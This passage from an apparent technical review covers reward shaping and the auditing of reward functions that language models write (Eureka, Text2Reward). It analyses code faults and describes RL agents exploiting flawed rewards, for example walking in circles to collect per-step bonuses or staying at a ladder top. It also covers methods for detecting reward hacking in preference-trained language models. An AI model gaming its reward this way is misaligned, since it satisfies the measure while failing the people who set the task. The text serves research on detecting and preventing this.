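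A posture bonus works in the same way as a reward for closeness, since a robot can collect it by standing upright without going anywhere. An energy penalty cannot be a potential-based term, because when a robot moves around and returns to its earlier state, the changes in potential cancel but the energy penalties add up. A given posture bonus or energy penalty may be harmless, but the theorem does not cover it, so someone has to compare its size with the rest of the reward, as in the key example.

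Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own generated programs, which leave out the discount factor and penalise lack of progress. The theorem compares a task reward with the same reward plus shaping, but in Eureka and Text2Reward the language model writes the whole reward program. In Eureka's Humanoid example, the term for forward speed serves as the task reward, but nothing in the program marks it as such. Someone has to decide which terms define the optimum before checking whether the other terms preserve it.

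Programmers can convert some existing bonuses into potential-based form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for converting exploration bonuses, which often depend on the agent's whole history. The method requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent will do later. In tests on MiniGrid's key-and-door task and Cliff Walking, another small grid task, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and some sped up training.

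Such conversions are easy to get wrong. According to Forbes and colleagues, an earlier method came with a proof that it preserved the optimal policies, but other researchers later showed that it protected only the first action in each episode. They instead proposed reducing the weight of the added terms during training until it reaches zero. The agent then finishes training on the task reward alone, but it loses the help of the added terms.

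### Terms that should change the optimum

Some added terms are meant to change the best behaviour. Language to Rewards, for example, adds a penalty on fast movements. The racing agents in Gran Turismo needed a term that discouraged touching other cars, even when contact would help them win.

Putting such a term into potential-based form would defeat its purpose. Suppose Φ is −1 while a car touches another and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.95, the agent receives −0.95 when it makes contact. If it breaks contact one step later, it receives +1, which is worth 0.95 after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so an agent that gains a place by ramming another car will still ram it.

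A term that exists only to speed up learning should therefore have potential-based form, or at least be too small to change the best policy. A term that expresses a real preference belongs to the task reward and should be judged by whether its weight is right. No theorem can determine that weight, for example how many seconds of lap time one collision is worth.

Some terms both help the agent learn and express a preference about how it behaves. The torso-height reward in the Humanoid example may help the figure learn, because a figure that stays upright can practise running, but people also prefer to see it run upright. The term's effect on the optimal gait is a fault if the term is only a learning aid and intended if it expresses a preference, but the code is the same in both cases.

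### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An error in the size of a term can matter a great deal even when the term looks small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a model with three states:

- The common state pays 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal comes next and pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
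- The terminal goal pays a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state.

A policy's score is its average reward per step. The best policy always moves on and earns ε(M − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 because the agent has to pass through it. With a reward for success of M = 100 and ε = 0.01, staying there earns 5 per step under the designer's reward, while moving on earns about 1.03 because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The optimal policy under the designer's reward is therefore to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, whereas moving on would earn 0.97. Even a much smaller error would have this effect, since for these values of M and ε the agent stays whenever the instrumental goal's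 assigned reward exceeds 0.99. Assigning it 1 instead of its true value of −1 would be enough.

Marklund and colleagues generalize this by mixing the true reward r with V*, the value of each state. A state's value is how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there. The mixed reward is (1 − β)r + βV*, up to a change of scale, where β is the degree of confusion between means and ends. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the optimal policy under the mixed reward is the worst possible one if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In their proof, ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below about 0.033 and M above 900. For β = 0.01, M has to exceed 90,000, so the proof covers smaller values of β only in more extreme environments.

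They suggest that two conditions make a task sensitive to this kind of error:

- States with high reward exist, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- States with high value exist that the agent can visit often, although their true reward is well below average.

The theorem applies only to the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. But the key task closely resembles their model. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can hold the key at every step. Marklund and colleagues also describe an agent that other researchers trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward model learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned model rewarded the agent for being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

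The same knowledge does no harm when it is used as a potential. Ng and colleagues recommend V* as Φ when it is available. With Φ = V*, an optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and any other action has less, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones one step at a time. In the three-state model, staying at the instrumental goal would earn no extra reward, because the potential would not change.

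### Letting a model supply only the potential

If the choice of Φ cannot change the optimal policies, a language model can supply it without anyone having to trust the model. Several systems from 2026 use this idea. For example, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) adds a potential-based term to a sparse success bonus and includes a proof that the optimal policies stay the same.

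*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the object, such as a drawer or a light switch, is in its target position. A vision-language model is given a one-sentence goal and pairs of images from the robot's attempts, and picks the image in each pair that is closer to the goal. A small network learns to predict these choices. Its output, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, is used as the potential, except in final states, where the potential is zero.

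The vision-language model was often wrong. It was right 75% of the time on opening a microwave, 59% on pressing a button, and 48% to 49% on opening a drawer and a door. Always choosing the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On the four tasks from one of the two benchmarks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

Even so, agents with the learned potential did better than agents with the sparse reward alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the drawer and the door. On the button task, they also reached the optimal policy faster than agents trained on a hand-designed dense reward. Müller and Kudenko compared this with a modified version of an earlier method, which added its learned network's output directly to the sparse reward. This direct reward helped about as much as the potential on the window and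 microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, stove burner and light switch tasks. Each result comes from only five training runs, but the pattern fits the theorem, under which label errors can change the optimal policy only when the network's output is itself a reward.

They then replaced the vision-language model with a program whose labels were right a fixed share of the time, and trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy on the door task. When fewer than half of the labels were right, the agents tended to start out worse than agents with no shaping. But the agents learned to open the door even when every label was wrong.

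The method needs only modest computing power. It makes 20 queries every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in a run of a million steps, and the vision-language models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, run on a single graphics card. It also needs a correct sparse reward, which these simulators provide. Its shaping terms are not readable, because the potential is a neural network. To know what the optimal policies are, someone checking the system would need to check the sparse reward, the shaping formula and the treatment of final states, but would not need to read the network.

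Another system shows why these details matter. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to break a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. They use this score as the potential and conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policies.

Their formula does not fully support this. It scores the states before and after each step under the same subgoal, even if the agent completes that subgoal during the step. Suppose the agent picks up the key and its score for "get the key" rises to 1. On the next step, the formula starts from its score for "open the door", which may be 0.2. The two numbers do not cancel, so the agent keeps the difference of 0.8, before discounting, as an ordinary bonus for completing the subgoal. Scoring the new state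 under the new subgoal would restore the guarantee.

Final states cause a second problem. Hounwanou and colleagues check their result on a task with three states, where the agent gets 1 for moving forward twice and loses 0.1 each time it goes back to the start. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a best return of 0.71, which is correct only if the final state keeps its potential. If the final state's potential were zero, as Grześ requires, the return would be −0.1. The best policy is the same in all four cases they try, but a potential of −3 everywhere would change it. The shaping would then add 0.3 per step, and an agent that never finished could get a return of about 2.53, compared with 1.47 for finishing. This case would not arise in their system because their language model's scores are never negative, but they claim that their proposition covers any bounded potential.

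Their training experiment does not test the shaping, because they switched it off. The system needs about two calls to the language model for every step, and training would have taken weeks on their processors. A million-step run would need about two million calls, compared with Müller and Kudenko's 5,000. Without shaping, agents that received the model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes on a 6×6 key-and-door task, and ordinary agents in 28.1%. Each group had only three runs of 30,000 steps, far fewer steps than the task normally needs. The subgoals were also useless in practice because their wording never matched the phrases the software used to recognize a completed subgoal, so every agent stayed on its first one.

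### Optimal policies and trained networks

Even a perfect potential can fail to help in the time available. In an earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents to cross a 25×25 grid using the optimal value function as the potential (Φ = V*). The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and updates it from experience. They learned quickly when all the estimates started at 0.01, but had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps when the estimates started at 1 or −1. An agent whose estimates start too high has to try every action before it can recognize the best one, while an agent whose estimates start too low tends to repeat whatever it tried first.

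The sign of a shaping reward can also mislead an agent early in training. If the potential is positive, the factor γ turns a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.95 and a current potential of 0.5, any improvement smaller than about 0.026 earns a negative reward. The agent gets the difference back later, so its total return is unaffected, but a learning algorithm that has seen only a few steps may respond to the penalty.

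The theorem describes which policies are optimal, but not which policy a neural network will have learned when training stops. The learned policy may not be optimal, and if it is, it may be one of several optimal policies. In the earlier example, where the door is locked in every training room, always fetching the key and fetching it only when the door is locked are both optimal in training, with or without a potential-based bonus for the key. But the bonus does change the rewards that the network learns from, so it could affect which of the two policies the network learns.

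## What an audit of reward code can find

Most of the terms that language models write fall outside the shaping theorem, so someone has to check them case by case. When the reward is a program, the checker can read it, do arithmetic with it and run it. Ma and colleagues present this as one of Eureka's advantages. In an appendix, they print an expert's reward for a task called PushBlock, with disabled lines from earlier attempts still in the code. Eureka's program, printed beside it, is much shorter, and they call it "clean and interpretable".

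The short program also makes a fault easy to see. PushBlock has two hands, two blocks and two goals. The expert's code compares one position with the left goal and another with the right goal. Eureka's program compares a single object position with both goals, so nothing in it depends on a second block. Ma and colleagues do not mention this.

### What readable code makes possible

A program's inputs limit what it can reward. If a driving reward takes the car's speed and position but nothing about acceleration or the passengers, it can't penalise a rough ride, and a reader can see that from the first line. If the reward is a neural network that takes camera images, a reader can't tell from its inputs whether it has learned to detect a rough ride.

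An auditor can use the constants to do the kind of arithmetic that exposed the bonus for holding the key. A programmer can also change one number and know that everything else is unchanged, whereas retraining a reward network on new comparisons may change its output anywhere. Comparing two versions of the Humanoid program line by line would have revealed both terms that GPT-4 dropped in the fourth round.

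An auditor can also call the reward function on invented states, such as an object spinning at 4, 5.1, 6 and 10 radians per second. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas each Eureka search took Ma and colleagues up to a day on eight high-end graphics processors. An auditor can run a reward network on chosen inputs too, but may have to produce a realistic image of each state, and the network returns one number with no breakdown.

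The values that Eureka logs for each reward term can reveal problems that the success score misses. In the CatchUnderarm task, one hand passes an object to another, and the expert's reward depends on the object's position and orientation. The logged rotation value stayed at about 2.2 throughout training. GPT-4 rescaled the term on the grounds that the agent could not optimise it as written. But the logged value is an angle in radians, and 2.2 radians is the average angle between two random orientations. The policy had apparently learned nothing about orientation, and the success score could not show this because it measures only distance. The log was also easy to misread because it lists the angle as `rot_reward`, although a larger angle means a lower reward.

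### The spin penalty

The spin penalty in Eureka's appendix, for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation, has the same flaw as the one described earlier, with different constants. If ω is the speed of rotation, the program subtracts

exp(−10(ω − 5)) when ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty is about 0.90 at a speed of 5.01. It falls to 0.37 at 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and 0.00005 at 6. GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for large angular velocities, but the term barely penalizes an agent that spins the object fast.

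The penalty can even discourage slowing down. Suppose the object is spinning at 6 and the agent slows it to 5.2 on one step and 5.05 on the next. The penalties for those steps are 0.14 and 0.61, while the rotation reward averaged only 0.32 per step in the previous round of training. But an object that starts at rest has to cross the same narrow band just above 5 to spin faster, so the term may still keep some policies below that speed. Replacing the exponential with 1 minus the exponential would make the penalty rise with speed, from zero at a speed of 5 towards 1.

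The program contains a second, harmless mistake. Eureka's prompt requires an adjustable constant for each transformed term, so GPT-4 defined `rotation_temp = 20.0`. But the formula for the rotation reward hard-codes 20 instead of using the constant, so changing `rotation_temp` would not affect the reward.

### The orientation term

Another printed program for the same task scored 1.45 on the scale where the expert's reward scores 1. It compares the object's orientation with the target using quaternions, sets of four numbers that encode orientations. Multiplying the two quaternions entry by entry and adding the results gives a number d between −1 and 1. Every orientation has two encodings with opposite signs, so both d = 1 and d = −1 mean the object matches the target. At d = 0, the object is half a turn away.

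GPT-4 replaced d with min(d, 1 − d), adding a comment that this keeps the value between 0 and 1. It does not, because d can be negative. The rotation term is exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d)), which gives these values:

| d | Angle from the target | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |

An object half a turn from the target therefore earns as much as one that matches it with d = 1. If d is positive, turning the object from 120° away to 180° away increases the reward. But the highest reward in the table, 1.65, is also for an object that matches the target. From half a turn away, the agent can increase its reward by turning the object so that d falls towards −1, which leads to the correct orientation. This may help explain why a policy trained on such an odd formula did so well. An auditor who noticed only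 the tie between d = 0 and d = 1 would have found a real fault but overestimated its effect on training.

The earlier program makes the opposite mistake with the same property of quaternions. Its rotation reward is close to zero at d = −1, although the object matches the target. The expert's code for CatchUnderarm avoids both mistakes with a formula that gives the same angle for either encoding.

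The orientation program also scores the fingertips wrongly. A fingertip within 10 centimetres of the object's centre scores exp(−10 × distance), or about 0.61 at 5 centimetres. A fingertip farther away scores 1, the maximum, because the code multiplies its distance by zero. The program averages these scores, multiplies the average by the rotation term, and subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is more than 10 centimetres away. When the rotation term is 1, the reward is 0.61 with every fingertip at 5 centimetres and 0.50 with all of them beyond 10 centimetres. When the rotation term is 1.65, the rewards are 1.00 and 1.15, so a hand that has let go of the object gets the higher reward. Such a hand cannot turn the object to the next target, which may be why this fault did not ruin the policy.

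A careful reader can find all of these faults without training anything. But Ma and colleagues printed both programs without pointing out the faults, and offered the second as an example of a reward that beats the expert's. Publishing readable code made it possible to find the faults but did not ensure that anyone looked for them.

### Faults that need the environment's code

Some faults can't be found by reading the reward program alone. In the Humanoid exchange, where a person commented on each gait, GPT-4 wrote its rewards over an unlabelled array of 108 observations and referred to entries by number. When the person complained about squat jumps, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which the code detects by checking whether entries 54 and 55 are zero.

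The environment's code, which Ma and colleagues print elsewhere in the appendix, shows that entries 54 to 74 of the array hold the forces at the figure's 21 joints and that the readings from its separate force sensors begin at entry 75. The "jumping" penalty therefore depends on the forces at two joints. It also counts the zeros across all the copies of the figure training in parallel and subtracts the total from every copy's reward, because GPT-4 left out the instruction that keeps the copies separate. The figure's gait changed in the next round, but the penalty is unlikely to be the reason, because it does not measure jumping.

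The comment beside the line describes exactly what the person had asked for. A reader who trusted it would have approved the change, and so would one who checked only that the formula matched the comment. Finding the fault requires counting through the array, which named variables are supposed to make unnecessary.

### From the program to the policy

Even a correct reading of the code shows only what the program rewards. A policy's behavior also depends on how the reward terms combine, how the environment responds and what the learning algorithm finds.

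Terms that look like parts of a sum can override one another. The Humanoid program's penalty for a low torso replaces everything calculated before it with −1, so a figure that crouches loses all its reward for speed. In Eureka's program for opening a cabinet with a robot arm, three terms have equal weight. Two reward closeness to the handle and never exceed 1. The third is exp(20 × opening), which is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,400 at 0.39, the opening that counts as success. Once the drawer starts to move, the other terms hardly matter. Eureka's rules of thumb recommend rescaling a term that is so much larger than the others, but here the dominant term measures the task itself. The program scored 11.98 on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1.

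The first program for turning an object, which had no spin penalty, shows how much the environment matters. Its only term rises to nearly 1 as the object approaches the target orientation. When the object comes within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, the environment counts a success and sets a new target, usually far enough away that the term drops close to zero. If the hand can hold the object steady, the policy that earns the most reward keeps it just outside that range, collecting about 0.99 per step without ever succeeding.

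The trained policy did not do this. Its success score was 9.29, which means it reached more than nine targets in a row on average, and its average reward was about 0.32 per step. Perhaps the hand could not hold the object still enough, or the learning algorithm never found the strategy. An auditor who worked out the optimal policy correctly would have predicted a score of zero. The fault is still in the program, and a better learning algorithm or longer training might expose it. Eureka's final scores might not show this, because Ma and colleagues take the best of ten checkpoints from each training run. A policy that improved and then learned to avoid success would keep its earlier score.

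Comparing a generated reward with an expert's is also inconclusive. Ma and colleagues calculated both rewards for every transition in a training run and measured the correlation. Most of Eureka's rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards but trained better policies than those rewards did. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, including −0.26 for the orientation program and −0.30 for the cabinet program. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can "discover novel reward design principles" that run counter to human intuition.

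The orientation program's faults offer a simpler explanation. Its rotation term increases over part of the range as the object turns away from the target, and its fingertip score is highest when the fingers are far from the object. Either fault could lower the correlation. Correlation is also a poor test of whether two rewards favour the same behaviour, because adding a potential-based term can change the reward on every transition without changing which policies are best. A low or negative correlation is a reason to read a program closely, but it does not show that the program is inventive or wrong.

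### Eight sanity checks

Auditors can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing whole episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome? | Readable terms |
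| Preference order | Does the reward rank two clearly unequal episodes correctly? | The total reward of each episode |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk of failure does the reward accept before it favours doing nothing? | The total reward of each episode |
| Learnable loopholes | Does a trained policy's bad habit earn it extra reward? | A trained policy and its rewards |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Readable terms |
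| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | Readable terms |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune the reward until agents did well? | The history of the design |
| Incomplete description | Do the designers leave out the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode? | The published description |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, often by writing to the researchers. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the eight publications with shaping terms that were studied in detail, none separated those terms from the task reward or discussed whether they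 preserved the optimal policies.

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate the total reward in both cases for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher total.

The other two failed the check on risk. An example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, shows how it works. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

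10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert this figure into distance. There are five successful trips for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through a sixth, so the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres, that is 55 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared the results for the nine rewards with a rough estimate of how often drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. A low crash penalty can also help an untrained agent that would otherwise learn never to move, but they point out that designers could start with a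 low penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

These were ordinary formulas that people had written and could read. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Eureka automates the same procedure, so its programs fail the seventh check by design. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), found that such problems had persisted. Several of the newer reward functions had no term for passenger comfort, and some rewarded distance travelled or speed even if the car was driving away from its destination. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a standard framework for validating rewards.

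### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Checking one pair of episodes can show that a reward is wrong, but not how wrong it is. Muslimani and colleagues extend the idea with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of episodes, or says which is better in each of several pairs. The auditor then calculates the total discounted reward of each episode and counts how often the reward function agrees with the person:

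σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y the pairs that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

A fourth option in the driving example could be a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would choose to stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them as most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient in tasks without a fixed end if the two episodes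 in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

They tested it with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants played the game and saw a ranking of 12 episodes with videos. They then chose between two reward functions at a time, and the researchers trained agents on both to see which produced better policies.

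Participants picked the better reward function 65% of the time when they had only the functions and the ranking, where guessing would give 50%. Just over half of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and with an added chart of the two rankings, 95%. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

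This is the closest evidence on how accurately trained readers can predict behaviour from a reward function, though the functions were much simpler than Eureka's programs. The researchers chose pairs that looked misleading, for instance because their numbers had very different scales, so 65% may underestimate how well people do on ordinary reward functions. Three of the 11 participants made no mistakes even without help. Participants had the ranking in every condition, so the coefficient gave them no new information about what the expert wanted. It only spared them adding up the rewards, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out what each function implied for a whole episode.

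Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The practitioners had descriptions and pseudocode of all eight terms, and 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's choice between the clips in each pair. Each time they changed a weight, they saw each clip's new total reward. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

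Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it (p = 0.042). Participants with the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. The groups were so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain. In the group of five without the coefficient, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four's almost never. Those four knew what every term meant and could adjust every weight, but still could not produce a reward that reliably taught the agent to land.

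The coefficient depends on which episodes the person ranks. A reward that gives points for holding a key and standing still can score 1 if none of the episodes shows an agent doing this. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking episodes with clearly different behaviour, which they obtained by partly training agents on various rewards. In their grid world, 12 such episodes gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a robot hand can fail in many more ways.

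Anyone who can run a reward function on recorded episodes can compute the coefficient without reading any code, so the method works for networks as well as programs. In the later study, Muslimani and colleagues use a smooth version of the coefficient to train reward networks. On three standard simulated tasks, these did as well as or better than networks trained in the usual way. A high coefficient on the comparisons used in training is not independent evidence that the reward is right, so an auditor would need new comparisons.

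### Inspecting learned reward models

People train reward models because they often cannot write down what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that users may understand their goal only implicitly. The Humanoid exchange illustrates the difficulty, since one of the ten terms was meant to penalize jumping but did not measure it. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train a backflip without anyone having to define one.

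Such a model is harder to audit, but auditors can still check preference orders and risk tolerance, or calculate the alignment coefficient, because these require only total rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could partly evaluate learned rewards. The three checks that need readable terms are difficult to run on a network.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked inside learned reward networks using saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of an input affects the output. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment, a fault an auditor would want to catch. But the methods tended to highlight changes in reward that did not matter, so Michaud and colleagues suggest that reward models may need different tools from those used on policies.

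More recent work tries to turn a network's output into something like a list of terms. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, study language models trained on human preferences. They first train a new reward network to distinguish a model's answers after that training from its answers before it. The final layer of this network is a weighted sum of its internal activity. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a small number of features, and rewrite the reward as

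R ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢfᵢ + c

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in an answer, ωᵢ is its fixed weight and c is a constant. To find the features responsible for reward hacking, they take known examples of it and look for features that contribute much more to the reward than usual, by at least two standard deviations.

The reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones, and the features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision. This is good evidence that auditors can find known kinds of fault in a learned reward. But the method needs existing examples of the fault, and researchers must interpret each feature by looking at the answers that activate it most. The resulting sum also only approximates a reconstruction of the original reward, while the sum in a reward program is the reward itself. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation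 of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, which trains one model to look for weaknesses in a reward model and another to detect them from the reward model's internal activity.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people audit reward programs better than learned reward models. An experiment could plant the same fault in both, such as ignoring one of two blocks, and give auditors equal time and the best available tools for each. It could then count the faults they found and the false alarms they raised, and test whether they could predict what an agent trained on each reward would do.

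Related studies address different questions. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviews experiments on explaining rewards to people. It found none that compared a broad set of techniques across several domains, and no comprehensive way to measure whether people had understood a reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study on correcting a learned reward. Before participants demonstrate a task, the robot explains which feature it is uncertain about, shows its behaviour or gives no feedback, depending on the condition. The study measures how useful the demonstrations are for retraining, so it tests teaching rather than fault-finding.

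A reader can prove from the program, with a few lines of arithmetic, that a penalty has the wrong shape, a variable is missing or a bonus is too large. Methods for learned reward models do not yet give that certainty, but the existing evidence does not show that code is easier to audit overall. Comparing total rewards over whole episodes gives the best predictions of what a policy will do, and it works for both coded and learned rewards. Reading the code also helps only if someone does it carefully. The driving rewards were readable, yet most of them still gave more reward for crashing than for staying parked.

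Language models could do some of this reading. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether an agent's fix is correct. These tests are sparse rewards written as code. The researchers used language models as judges and found that 55% of the tasks they examined had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. The researchers could not fully characterise the judges' biases, so they published every verdict with its evidence for others to check.

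## Generated terms that agents exploit in training

Agents do not exploit every fault that a careful reader can find. Eureka's first program for turning an object gave more reward for holding it just short of the target than for reaching the target, yet the trained hand kept reaching targets. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that the shaping theorem does not cover such rewards. Only experiments can therefore show how often agents exploit them, and three studies from 2026 provide evidence.

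### Walking in circles

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 environments. Nine are MiniGrid grid worlds, two ask a simulated robot arm to reach a point, and two ask a simulated body to run or hop. They usually trained ten agents per method, each on its own generated program. When they examined programs from a basic prompt, they found three kinds of failure:

- **Reward flooding:** small payments at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for the task.
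- **Misreading the environment:** the program uses the wrong number for an action, or reads a field that does not exist.
- **Weak shaping:** the bonuses are too small to help. This was rarer.

A clear case of flooding comes from the 8×8 key-and-door task, where one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward while succeeding in only about 5% of episodes.

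The calculation is the same as for the key-holding bonus. At γ = 0.99, 0.02 per step adds up to as much as 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. An agent in a small room has to turn, so it cannot earn the bonus on every action. But if it takes two steps forward for every turn, circling still earns about 1.33. Even an agent next to the goal would earn more by walking away and circling, as long as enough of the episode remained. The circling followed from the reward as written, and anyone who had done this calculation before training could have predicted it.

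The misreadings of the environment came largely from the short prompt. When the researchers described every action and field in full, all the programs they tested passed automatic checks for invalid actions and undocumented fields. These checks cannot detect a valid action number used for the wrong action.

### Sending the results back to the language model

Wang and colleagues repair bad programs by first training an agent on each one for 500 episodes. If the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes, they warn Haiku of reward hacking in the next prompt. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, they warn it that the shaping is too weak. Every revision prompt also includes a fixed list of common mistakes, such as giving a bonus at every step. After up to three rounds, they train a new agent on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

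The table shows average success rates over the last hundred episodes for six of the MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | Task reward only | First program | Refined program | Hand-designed shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key to reach an object in a locked room) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (fetch a box from a locked room) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
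| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap (reach the goal through a gap in a strip of lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal in four connected rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the first three tasks, random behaviour rarely earns the task reward, and the added terms helped. In the last three, agents learned more from the task reward alone than from Haiku's first programs. On FourRooms, even the researchers' own shaping made agents worse. The other three grid worlds were too hard for every method, with success rates below 8%.

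First programs on the 8×8 task averaged 58.3% success, with a standard deviation of 47 points. To find the source of this variation, the researchers trained five agents on each of five programs. They estimate that the choice of program accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%. Training on a single generated program is therefore very risky.

Much of the gain from refinement came from general advice that a person could write before seeing any results. When Haiku received only the success rate and average reward, with a request for something better, success fell to 68.6% on the 8×8 task and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received the fixed list of mistakes, but no warnings about its own program, agents reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The specific warnings may have added something, but ten runs were too few to tell. Writing three programs and keeping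 the best did nearly as well as refinement on the 8×8 task, at 92.3%, and reached 60.1% on KeyCorridor.

Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter test with three language models. They used the same detailed prompt, which already advised against repeated bonuses, for both the first program and its refinement, and compared each refinement with the program it started from.

| Model | Task | First program | Refined program |
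|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Key and door, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | Key and door, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key and door, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

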